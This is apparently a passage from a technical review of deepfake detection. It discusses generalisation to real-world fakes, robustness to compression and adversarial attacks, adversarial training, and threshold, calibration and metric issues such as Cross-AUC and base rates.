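The benchmark was also checked for shortcuts. Each type of real scene comes mostly from one source, so a detector could learn to recognise the source. Leaving out any one source kept Tau-Anchor's AUC between 93.3% and 94.9%. The real clips also had varying frame rates after processing, which was another possible shortcut. When the test was restricted to clips with matching rates, Tau-Anchor scored 95.7% and the other detectors between 61.1% and 81.2%.

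### Where results stand

The table gives the best AUC in each test for two groups, openly available detectors used as published and commercial tools.

| Test | Items | Best open detector | Best commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 1,975 | 56% | 90% |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, images | 232 | 75% | 96% |
| VendorBench-100, images | 100 | 87% | 98% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, videos | 2,036 | 63% | 79% |
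| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, videos | 173 | 74% | 78% |
| CivicBench, videos | 13,432 | 78% | not tested |

Most open detectors fail on real-world fakes, as is commonly claimed. That claim is out of date for the best commercial image tools, which rank at least 9 in 10 fake–real pairs correctly in all three image tests. Video detection is clearly worse, but the newest commercial video result in the table dates from September 2025, and these products change often.

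The rows don't form a trend over time, because each test used different detectors and different material. Commercial companies may also have trained their detectors on some of the circulating items. For example, fact-checkers had already published verdicts on the political fakes, so a company could have collected those fakes with their labels.

### Shortcuts or plain novelty

The earlier sections gave evidence that detectors use shortcuts, but a detector could also fail on new fakes because those fakes lack the traces it learned to detect. Tests in which only one factor changes can help separate the two explanations.

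FaceShifter's fakes use the same real videos as FF++, so the people, cameras and backgrounds are identical. Yermakov and colleagues report that GenD's PE version falls from 98.9% on the four FF++ manipulations to 87.6% on FaceShifter. ForAda falls from 96.8% to 82.0%, and Effort falls by less than 3 points. A change in the real footage can't explain these losses. It also can't explain why GenD scores lower on Celeb-DF++ than on Celeb-DF v2, since those two datasets share their real videos. New generators and new kinds of manipulation are enough to cause substantial losses.

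Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) also tested five detectors on six datasets in *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* and found that they failed on datasets absent from their training. Giving the detectors examples from the new dataset helped to some extent. The detectors had learned properties specific to particular synthesis methods, which may be real traces of forgery, but some neurons contributed to detection on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

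Chandra and colleagues found that the detectors GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3 points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models (a family of generators that includes OpenAI's Sora) than on other videos. After the detectors were fine-tuned on data that included other diffusion videos, the gap shrank to 5.4 points. Chandra and colleagues attribute the original gap mainly to the detectors' unfamiliarity with diffusion videos.

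That reading is reasonable, but fine-tuning could also have taught the detectors a new shortcut. The team identified diffusion videos partly by their watermarks, and a visible watermark would be an easy cue to learn. This is more of a concern for detectors that analyse the full frame, because a face crop would usually exclude a watermark in the corner. The benchmark also contains slightly different versions of the same item, such as two crops of one video. If one version was in the training set and another in the test set, some of the improvement came from leakage.

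The deficit was harder to reduce for unfamiliar kinds of manipulation. On videos that mix real and fake faces, it fell from 31 to 16.9 points. On videos with alterations outside the face, it grew from 17.4 to 35.5 points, presumably because fine-tuning improved performance only on the other videos. More training examples can't help much if the detector's design discards the altered part of the frame.

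Detectors also mistake real videos for fakes. In CivicBench, the published detectors flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of real clips as fake, although Cakiroglu and colleagues had set their thresholds to flag 5%. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, GenConViT flagged 31% of the real videos at its default threshold and missed half the fakes. Missing generator traces can't explain errors on real footage, so a shortcut learned in training is the more likely cause.

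It is less clear which feature the detectors were using. Lin and colleagues compared the power spectra, which show the balance of coarse and fine detail, of the political images and laboratory datasets. Both the real and the fake political images differed from the laboratory ones, probably because most had passed through social media and were smaller and more compressed than the portraits in research collections. But when Cakiroglu and colleagues shrank and re-encoded 924 real clips to resemble generated ones, no detector's AUC changed by more than 5 points. Resolution and compression therefore seem to explain only a small part of the poor results on CivicBench.

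By contrast, Hive's errors were mostly fakes accepted as real. The error rates that Lin and colleagues published imply that it missed 93 of the 141 fake political videos and flagged only 3 of the 32 real ones. Their commentary describes this as a tendency to flag real videos, but the rate they cite is the share of fakes accepted as real. One would expect such errors with new generators, but also with a detection threshold set too high.

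Both explanations are therefore partly right, and how much each contributes probably differs between detectors. An experiment could estimate this by applying the FF++ manipulation programs to footage from social media, and current programs to the original FF++ videos. FaceShifter covers the second part on a small scale, but none of the tests on circulating material included the first.

### Older and newer training data

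If novelty is a large part of the problem, training on recent fakes should help. To test this, Yermakov and colleagues trained three models, one each on FF++ (2019), Face Forensics in the Wild (2021) and DeepSpeak v2 (2025), and evaluated each model on benchmarks released between 2019 and 2025.

The model trained on DeepSpeak v2 did well on its own test set but poorly on older ones such as FF++ and Celeb-DF v2. The model trained on FF++ did as well or better on a wider range of datasets, including many recent ones. Yermakov and colleagues conclude that new deepfakes don't replace the challenges posed by old ones, and recommend training on both. The result also contradicts Dolhansky and colleagues, who thought that FF++ was too small for detectors trained on it to generalise.

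The experiment used only one dataset for each year, so it can't show that age itself matters. DeepSpeak v2 contains many avatars, while most of the test sets consist of pasted faces, so the FF++ model may have had the advantage of training on the more common kind of fake. The self-blending experiments described earlier support this. Training on DeepSpeak v2's real videos transferred well once self-blends replaced the dataset's own fakes, so the weakness lay in those fakes or in how they differed from the real videos.

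The tests also used only academic datasets. FTCN and Styleflow were trained on FF++ too, and they transferred well to such datasets but failed on the videos Chandra and colleagues collected.

### Better tuning

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, argue that the first results on Deepfake-Eval-2024 understate how well open detectors can perform. They revisited one of the simplest approaches, a linear probe on a standard image encoder. Chandra and colleagues had reported 63% accuracy for it after fine-tuning, but that detector labelled every image fake, so its accuracy was just the share of fakes in the test set.

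Castaneda and colleagues reached 81% with each of two encoders, using a lower learning rate that periodically rose and fell. The commercial tool they used for comparison reached 82%. The better of the two encoders had an AUC of 89% and could catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any real images.

They present this as the effect of tuning, but they also retrained the whole encoder, which the original approach leaves frozen. Their early experiments with frozen encoders gave worse results. This fits GenD's evidence that general features need some adjustment before they are useful for detecting deepfakes.

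More importantly, 81% is an in-dataset score. The detector trained on 60% of the benchmark, while the commercial companies had access to none of it. The result shows that a newsroom or platform with about a thousand labelled images of the kind it receives could train a competitive detector cheaply, but not how long that detector would remain useful as the fakes change.

### Continual updating

Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, accept that any fixed detector will become outdated and propose to keep replacing it. BitMind draws on an open competition that rewards some participants for generating media that fools current detectors, and others for submitting detectors that catch it. The company periodically builds a new version of its product from the winning entries and the latest data.

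The April 2026 version scored 91.5% on the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and 82.2% on the videos. The best commercial tools that Chandra and colleagues tested scored 90% and 79%. Miyachi and Uys treat the image result as a tie and the video result as a marginal improvement at most. By then the benchmark's items were more than a year old, so the generators used to make them were no longer new to an updated detector.

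To test the effect of updating, they ran three successive versions on a fixed set of media from recent generators.

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

Only the November version was trained without data from these generators, so only its scores measure generalisation. The later gains show how quickly the company can adapt once it has examples, but they may also reflect changes in the detectors' design. Miyachi and Uys did not separate the effect of those changes from that of newer data.

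A second test used fakes that the competition's participants created more than two months after the April version was finished. That version caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos, and these rates changed little over three weeks. This is better evidence of generalisation because none of the items existed during training, although the training data may have included fakes from some of the same generators. The test set contained no real media, so the false positive rate is unknown.

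Updating a detector doesn't guarantee good performance on older fakes. The April image model, which analyses whole frames, scored 81.1% on FF++ and 67.4% on single frames from DFDC. A separate BitMind model for videos of people, which uses face crops, scored 94.7% on DFDC. Even this up-to-date system caught only 24% of the circulating video fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 at a threshold that flagged 1% of the real videos.

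## Robustness when the same video is degraded or attacked

Most fakes that circulate online have passed through at least one platform that shrank and recompressed them. Someone may also alter the file to keep a fake from being noticed. A test of robustness changes only the file and keeps the generator, the people and the scene the same, unlike a test of generalisation.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

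A claim of robustness has to name the changes it covers. Let f(x) be a detector's verdict on an item x, let y be the correct answer, and let T be a set of changes, such as compressing the file or halving its width. Leaving the file alone also counts as a member of T. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish three quantities, which for a deepfake detector amount to the following:

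- Average-case robustness is the probability that f(t(x)) = y for a random change t from T, with common changes more likely than rare ones.
- Stability is the probability that f(t(x)) = f(x) for such a change, whether or not the verdict is correct.
- Worst-case robustness is the share of items for which f(t(x)) = y under every change in T. Here T usually contains small alterations tailored to the particular model.

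Suppose a detector examines ten fakes in five versions, the original file and four altered copies, and misses one fake in each version, a different one each time. Its average-case robustness is 90%. Each altered version changes the verdict on two of the ten fakes, the one missed in that version and the one missed in the original. Verdicts therefore match the original's 80% of the time in each altered version and 100% of the time in the original itself, so stability over the five versions is (4 × 80% + 100%) ÷ 5 = 84%. The detector catches only five fakes in all five versions. An attacker who can choose the version could get the other five through, so worst-case robustness is 50%.

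Stability means little without accuracy, since a detector that labeled every video real would be perfectly stable. Good average-case results also don't guarantee good worst-case results. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

A detector can also generalise well without being robust. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested SBI, a detector that Shiohara and Yamasaki trained on self-blended images, on face swaps made with SimSwap. SBI reached an AUC of 95.5%, although it had never trained on SimSwap fakes. When the researchers shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels, its AUC fell to 38.6%. If a messaging app shrinks a fake when someone re-uploads it, the fake's score could drop from 0.8 to 0.3, and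 a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then classify it as real.

### How compression and resizing remove evidence

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is larger for fine patterns and for lower quality settings. Suppose a face-swap program leaves a fine pattern with a strength of 7. A step of 4 rounds the strength to 8, preserving the pattern with a small error, while a step of 20 rounds it to 0, erasing the pattern.

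Resizing has a similar effect because it merges neighbouring pixels. If the grain in a pasted face alternates between 5 levels above and 5 levels below the average, merging each pair of pixels cancels it out. Shrinking a face to a fifth of its width reduces a five-pixel blending seam to one pixel. GenD resizes each face crop, so it discards some fine detail even from a pristine high-resolution video.

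Compression can also make a real picture look more fake. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), social networks typically convert an uploaded picture's format, resize it, enhance it and then compress it as a JPEG. The edges between the JPEG's 8 × 8 pixel blocks often resemble traces of forgery.

In an early test, reported in *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), one round of ordinary video compression reduced a detector's accuracy from 98% to 61.2%. The compression setting, 23, is the same as in the version of FF++ on which GenD and most other recent detectors train, so part of that loss may come from unfamiliarity with compressed video, which training can fix. *DiffFake* (2025) largely removes this explanation by training one version of its detector on FF++ at setting 23 and another at the much heavier setting 40, then testing each on videos with matching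 compression. Heavier compression still made detection harder, presumably because it had destroyed much of the evidence.

Compression and blur affect recent detectors too. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated and manipulated images, reports that the detector Effort lost about 1 to 10 points, depending on the test, when JPEG quality fell from 75 to 50. Under strong blur, several otherwise competitive detectors lost more than 10% of their accuracy.

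### The Sumsub study

Pirogov and Artemev, of the identity-verification company Sumsub, used two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 face swaps from three collections of real photographs. They then ran six open-source detectors on the swaps. According to the paper's summary, fewer than half of the detectors exceeded an AUC of 60%. That is true for Inswapper, where two of the six did, but for SimSwap three did, which is exactly half.

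They then altered the fakes in three ways: shrinking them, compressing them as JPEGs, and improving them with an AI tool that restores blurry faces. The table shows AUCs for the SimSwap fakes. CADDM is the detector that Dong and colleagues designed to rely less on identity.

| Detector | Unaltered | Shrunk to 128 pixels | JPEG quality 75 | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 95.5% | 38.6% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
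| MAT | 79.7% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| CADDM | 78.2% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 59.8% |
| RECCE | 56.7% | 38.2% | 52.2% | 69.4% |
| M2TR | 55.3% | 63.1% | 55.3% | 53.3% |
| Xception | 51.7% | 62.9% | 54.9% | 20.2% |

Some scores rise because Pirogov and Artemev altered the fakes but not the real photographs. A detector that treats compression as a sign of forgery will do better on this test, but it would also flag compressed real photographs as fake. MAT's increase is therefore not evidence of robustness. Shrinking the fakes also had inconsistent effects, lowering MAT's AUC from 98.8% to 35.4% on one collection of photographs and raising it from 49.0% to 89.6% on another. This may be because MAT relies partly on differences in image quality between the fakes and the real photographs, which would be a shortcut.

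Altering only the fakes reasonably imitates fraud against an identity check, where a criminal may process a picture before submitting it and honest customers don't. But it poorly predicts how a detector would perform on a social network that compresses everything. Testing for that would require compressing the real photographs too.

### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

A 2026 competition at NTIRE, an annual workshop on image restoration and enhancement, avoided this problem by degrading both real and fake images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition attracted 337 participants and that 57 of their submissions reached the final leaderboard.

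The organisers gave participants 1,000 training images, half of them real, and let them add any public data. All the images were face crops, and the fakes were face swaps or reenactments. The training set had common degradations, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and colour or contrast changes. The public test set of another 1,000 images added fakes from another face-swap program and some less common degradations that the participants didn't know about in advance, including black-and-white filters and a faint, enlarged copy of the image laid over the original.

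Participants received the public test images, without labels, 24 hours before the deadline and could submit only once. This left little time to label the images by hand and train on them. To rule that out for the leading entries, the organisers ran the teams' code on a private test set, which added one manipulation method and two unusual degradations. The table gives the AUCs of the seven teams they tested this way.

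| Team | Pretrained encoders | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | DINOv3 | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| INTSIG | DINOv3, MetaCLIP2 | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Ant International | DINOv3 | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| HCMUS-Aqua | DINOv2, CLIP | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| ACVLab | CLIP | 84.6% | 80.1% |
| Reagvis Labs | CLIP, DINOv3 | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| HIT-VIRLAB | FSFM | 84.2% | 76.2% |

Ant International narrowly led on the public set but came third on the private one. Hopf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had trained on the test images. The private set also contained a new kind of fake, so the drop in performance there reflects both weak robustness and weak generalisation. The challenge reports no scores for the same images before degradation, so it is unclear how much of the error the degradations caused.

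The organisers conclude that the top methods generally combined large pretrained encoders with training on degraded images, and often used an ensemble of several models. The winner used a single DINOv3 model, so an ensemble wasn't essential. Its developers resized each training image to a random height and width between 384 and 1,152 pixels. Input size may also matter, since the top four teams gave their models larger images than the 224 by 224 pixels everyone else used. But those teams also tended to use bigger models, and the challenge didn't test these choices separately.

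Training on degraded images doesn't explain the whole ranking. The ninth-place team ran a published CLIP detector with no further training and scored 82.4% on the public set. The tenth-place team had trained Effort on heavily degraded images and scored 80.5%. *LOGER* (2026), the paper on INTSIG's entry, cites evidence that such training can't fully make up for lost detail but remains essential even with very large datasets.

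Some entries suggest that blending seams are unreliable evidence in degraded images. HCMUS-Aqua gave less weight to its close-up face model because noise obscures the edges of a pasted region. A team that trained only on self-blended images, made from the 500 real training photographs and then degraded, scored 68.7%, though the small number of photographs could also explain the low score.

### GenD under blur, compression and resizing

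Yermakov and colleagues tested GenD on faces blurred, compressed as JPEGs or resized, each at several strengths. GenD's training images included random blur and JPEG compression, so two of the three tests measure robustness to kinds of change that were in the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state such overlaps clearly. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

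A later comparison more clearly separates degradations a detector was trained on from those it wasn't. Yermakov and colleagues ran TwinD, GenD and four other detectors on 19 datasets with four degradations, applied one at a time. JPEG quality ranged from 80 down to 10, and the strongest noise typically changed a pixel's brightness by about 57 levels on a scale of 255. TwinD had the highest average AUC under every degradation at every strength. It had been trained with compression and blur but not with noise or downscaling, and its lead over GenD narrowed under those last two. At the strongest noise, the two detectors were level.

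TwinD had the highest AUC on degraded images, but it also started from a higher score on clean images, so its AUC didn't necessarily fall the least. Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend reporting the decline separately for this reason. In their tests on ordinary photographs, newer networks made fewer errors on degraded images than an older one did, but by one measure the newer networks' accuracy declined more.

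The TwinD comparison also doesn't test whether degradation stops a detector from finding the face, because the researchers degraded the face crops after finding the faces. A platform degrades the whole video first. In the NTIRE challenge, HCMUS-Aqua reported that its software initially failed to find the face in 15% of images, and that restoring the images before searching again reduced this to 1.8%.

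Detectors can also be trained on the degradations that a particular platform applies. *Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, 2025) describes a program that estimates a social network's compression and resizing settings from a few uploaded videos, then applies them to a whole dataset. On FF++ videos, detectors trained further on these imitations did about as well as detectors trained on videos actually uploaded to the networks. This saves thousands of uploads, but the settings would need checking whenever a platform changed its software.

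### Deliberate evasion

The danger of an attack depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can tailor an alteration to that detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker may only be able to submit files and see the results. An attacker with no access may instead use a transfer attack, which relies on an alteration that fooled a different detector. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic, because companies seldom publish their detectors' parameters and may notice repeated submissions.

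The three researchers, at the technology company Thales, trained five older detectors on FF++ and tested them against three known attacks. PGD and FGSM are general attacks on image classifiers, and FPBA was designed for detectors of AI-generated images. All three attacks altered images in ways meant to be invisible to people. The attack success rate is the share of altered images that the detector misclassifies.

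Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time on FF++ images when tailored to the same detector and 68.7% when tailored to a different one. PGD, the strongest attack, reached 99.6% and 89.8%. Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore gives only limited protection.

### What adversarial training buys

Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data so that the detector learns to classify them. Serrano and colleagues made these images 20% of the training set and compared 11 versions of the method. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over all three, so lower is better.

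| Altered images used in training | FF++, attack made on same design | FF++, attack made on another design | Celeb-DF v2, same design | Celeb-DF v2, another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, made on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| FPBA, made on all five detectors | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

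The gains are large on FF++. Training on alterations made with several detectors helps most against attacks tailored to a different detector design, which is what a defender would usually face. But on Celeb-DF v2, most of the versions in the table do slightly worse than no defence, and the best result is a reduction from 55.8% to 48.9%.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, if at all. The average AUC on FF++ was 95.4% without it and between 94.3% and 95.5% with it. On Celeb-DF v2, the average rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. These results show little of the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack that many researchers expect.

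A defender can't know which attack will come next, so Serrano and colleagues also trained on two attacks and tested on the third. The table compares those results with the undefended detectors' results, for attacks tailored to the same design.

| Attack left out of training | FF++, undefended | FF++, defended | Celeb-DF v2, undefended | Celeb-DF v2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
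| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 48.4% | 55.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 64.1% |

The defence still helps considerably against an unfamiliar attack if the images resemble the training data. But on Celeb-DF v2, it makes all three attacks more successful, with an increase of almost 19 points for FPBA.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfit to the marks that the attacks leave on FF++ images. If so, adversarial training has given the detectors a new shortcut. Alternatively, the training may have moved many scores across the threshold, which would raise the success rate but wouldn't show up in AUC.

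The Celeb-DF v2 figures need some caution because the success rate counts every altered image that a detector gets wrong, including those it would have misclassified without the attack, and these detectors were already much weaker on Celeb-DF v2. The attacks were also developed with detectors trained on FF++, the same data the defender used. The paper concludes that attackers don't need access to the defender's kind of data, but the experiment changed only the images under attack. An attacker whose own detector was trained on different data might do worse.

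The near-perfect defence on FF++ is also less secure than it looks, because Serrano and colleagues created all the test attacks with the original, undefended detectors and reused them on the defended ones. The 1.1% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know that the detector has been retrained. Someone with access to the retrained model could tailor a new attack to it, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new defences have often quickly failed in this way. Worst-case robustness has not been measured for these defended detectors or for GenD, whose developers did not test it against targeted attacks.

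## From score to verdict: thresholds, calibration and unequal errors

AUC measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, regardless of the threshold, so a detector with a near-perfect AUC can still give bad verdicts. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a detector scores every fake 0.9 and every real image 0.8. The AUC is 100% because every fake outranks every real image. But with a threshold of 0.5 the detector calls everything fake, and if half the images are real, its accuracy is 50%.

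Moving the threshold to 0.85 would fix this. The problem is harder if the same detector gives lower scores to images from a second source, say 0.2 for fakes and 0.1 for real images. Its AUC is 100% on each source separately, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 0.85 misses the second source's fakes, and one of 0.15 flags the first source's real images. With equal numbers of all four kinds of image, the best possible accuracy is 75%. The AUC over the pooled images is also 75%, because the second source's fakes rank below the first source's real images.

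### One threshold for four datasets

Cheng and colleagues trained ten existing detectors on four datasets together: FF++, Celeb-DF v2, a preview version of DFDC, and WildDeepfake. They tested each detector on held-out images from the same datasets, so no source was unfamiliar, and used a threshold of 0.5. The detector Effort had the highest pooled AUC, 89.5%, but its average accuracy was only 78.4%. The table compares Effort with DevDet, a modified version that the researchers built.

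| Dataset | Effort, fakes caught | Effort, real images accepted | DevDet, fakes caught | DevDet, real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ | 92.4% | 73.1% | 93.2% | 85.5% |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 98.5% | 52.1% | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| DFDC preview | 84.2% | 73.1% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| WildDeepfake | 65.5% | 88.2% | 82.1% | 87.0% |

Effort flags almost half of Celeb-DF's real images as fake, while on WildDeepfake its main error is missing fakes. Raising the threshold for calling an image fake would therefore improve results on Celeb-DF but worsen them on WildDeepfake. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the detector's features, which differ more between datasets than between real and fake images. The mix of real and fake training examples may also contribute. Celeb-DF has nearly ten times as many fake videos as real ones, so a detector that recognises its style can do well in training by favouring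 the label "fake".

DevDet adds a faint learned pattern to each image before detection, meant to raise the scores of fakes that the detector would otherwise accept without disturbing easy real images. Its average accuracy is 87.6%, about nine points higher than Effort's, and its verdicts are more consistent across familiar sources. On three collections absent from training, however, its accuracy differed from Effort's by little more than one point in either direction.

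*Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem on a dataset its detector had not trained on. The AUC stayed above chance in all three training runs, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell sharply.

### Two metrics called Cross-AUC

In 2026, two research groups proposed metrics to expose such shifts, and both called them Cross-AUC. Luo and colleagues compare the real images of one dataset with the fakes of another and average the AUC over all such pairs:

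Cross-AUC = sum of AUC(real images from i, fakes from j) ÷ K(K − 1)

Here K is the number of datasets, and i and j are always different, so five datasets give 20 pairs. Of the ten detectors they tested, ForAda had the highest ordinary average, 90.5%, but it fell to 88.1% on the new metric, just behind their own detector, SFAM, at 88.5%.

For the other nine detectors, including SFAM, the average changed by one point or less. The substantial drops that Luo and colleagues describe appear in individual pairs. For ForAda, combining Celeb-DF v1 with the DFDC preview gave an AUC of 98.0% or 66.5%, depending on which dataset supplied the real images. If a detector scores everything in one dataset higher, that dataset's fakes become easier to separate from the other's real images, but its real images become harder to separate from the other's fakes. These effects can largely cancel out in the average,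 so the lowest pair is more informative than the average.

The other metric, from *When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026), combines the AUC on each dataset with polarity, the Wasserstein distance between the detector's scores for real items and for fakes. This is the average distance one set of scores would have to move to match the other. Polarity is 1 if every real item scores 0 and every fake scores 1, and 0.1 in the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. When the two sets of scores are far apart, they can shift somewhat before a fixed threshold stops working.

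The lead author's doctoral thesis, Nguyễn (2026), in *Modeling and Exploiting Vulnerabilities for Deepfake Detection*, gives the formula:

Cross-AUC = H(A) + 0.5 × C, where C = −SD(A) + |H(P) − SD(P)|

A is the list of AUCs, one per dataset, and P is the list of polarities. H is the harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down strongly, and SD is the standard deviation. The formula is meant to penalise AUCs that vary between datasets and to reward high, stable polarity.

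The thesis tests seven detectors on seven datasets and compares the metric with the AUC on all the datasets pooled together.

| Detector | Average AUC | Pooled AUC | Cross-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForAda | 90.2% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| LAA-Net | 88.3% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| CADDM | 81.9% | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| SBI | 81.3% | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| RECCE | 81.1% | 76.9% | 73.3% |
| Xception | 74.7% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
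| SLADD | 69.5% | 57.2% | 58.4% |

The pooled AUC is between 1.8 and 12.3 points below the average, so the usual average overstates performance on mixed material. LAA-Net has the smallest drop, although its best threshold ranges from 0.03 on DFDC to 0.96 on DFD. Nguyễn attributes this to LAA-Net's high polarity.

For every detector, Cross-AUC is closer to the pooled result than the average is, and it moves LAA-Net ahead of ForAda, as pooling does. But it still ranks the middle three CADDM, SBI, RECCE, the reverse of their pooled order.

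The change at the top is also doubtful, because ForAda's published score does not follow from the published formula. ForAda's polarities are fairly high and steady, so C is about +12 points. Adding half of C to ForAda's harmonic mean of 89.7% gives about 95.7%, but the thesis reports 83.6%, which is the result of subtracting half of C instead. The formula reproduces the other six scores to within about 0.1 points. Applied as written, it would leave ForAda in first place and overstate its pooled AUC by almost ten points.

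Another problem is that the absolute value in the formula can make a larger standard deviation raise the score instead of lowering it. This would happen for four of the seven detectors, because the standard deviation of their polarities exceeds the harmonic mean.

Nguyễn also chose the harmonic mean and the factor of 0.5 because they fitted these results best. When the thesis adds an eighth dataset, MagicBrush, ForAda scores higher than LAA-Net on Cross-AUC (83.0% to 80.0%) but lower on pooled AUC (83.2% to 85.3%).

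Calculating polarity requires every item's score, and anyone who has those scores can calculate the pooled AUC directly. The pooled AUC gives large datasets more weight, but a researcher can correct for that by drawing the same number of items from each dataset.

### When fakes are rare

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms can be false if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes. The table shows how the result depends on the false positive rate.

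| False positive rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = (b × TPR) ÷ [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

where b is the base rate, the share of all items that are fake, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a fact-checker who receives equal numbers of real and fake videos, b is 0.5, and the detector in the first row is right in 95% of its alarms. The detector and threshold are the same in both cases, so a vendor can't state how reliable an alarm is without knowing the customer's material.

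The table is optimistic because it keeps the share of fakes caught at 90% even when the threshold is stricter. The April 2026 BitMind detector caught 24% of the circulating video fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 while flagging 1% of the real videos. At those rates, the platform would catch 24 fakes and receive 999 false alarms, so about 2.3% of the alarms would be correct.

Large-scale screening depends on performance at very low false positive rates, which AUC barely reflects. AUC averages the detection rate across all false positive rates, and those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range. A detector that catches 90% of fakes in that range and one that catches none could differ by less than 0.1 percentage points of AUC.

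A partial AUC, which covers only low false positive rates, can rank detectors differently from the full AUC. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, Trinh and Liu (2021) tested Face X-ray and an Xception network trained on blended faces on Celeb-DF. Xception had the higher full AUC, 84.1% to 79.8%, but Face X-ray had a slightly higher partial AUC for false positive rates up to 10%, 67.9% to 66.3%.

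Many benchmarks are too small to measure the false-alarm rates that a platform needs. Celeb-DF v2 has 178 real test videos, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.6%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent real videos without a false alarm.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Many detectors report their score as a probability. A detector is calibrated if these probabilities match how often items are fake. For example, about 70% of the videos it scores at 0.7 should be fake. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the items, and halving every score would leave that ranking unchanged.

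The Brier score measures how far the probabilities are from the truth:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that an item is fake, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real item. Lower values are better. The table gives the results for three detectors on a set in which half the items are fake.

| Score for fakes | Score for real items | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
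| 0.9 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.01 |

In the first row, each fake contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each real item (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.325. That is worse than giving every item 0.5, even though the ranking is perfect. The detector in the second row is perfectly calibrated, since half of the items it scores at 0.5 are fake, but it isn't useful because it can't tell the fakes from the real items. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the detector separates real from fake.

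With calibrated probabilities, a user can derive a threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Flagging an item with probability p of being fake risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Accepting it risks a missed fake, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed fake, the threshold should be 0.9. *DeepfakeImpact*, a 2026 benchmark, similarly criticizes standard metrics for treating all errors as equally serious, and proposes weighting each misclassified video by the social harm the error could cause. Such weights are hard to set objectively and may differ between a newspaper and a bank.

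A developer can recalibrate a detector by adjusting its scores to match the correct labels on a sample of material. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the AUC does not change. But the sample has to resemble the material the detector will check. A single adjustment can't correct Effort's errors on both Celeb-DF and WildDeepfake, because its scores are too high on one dataset and too low on the other.

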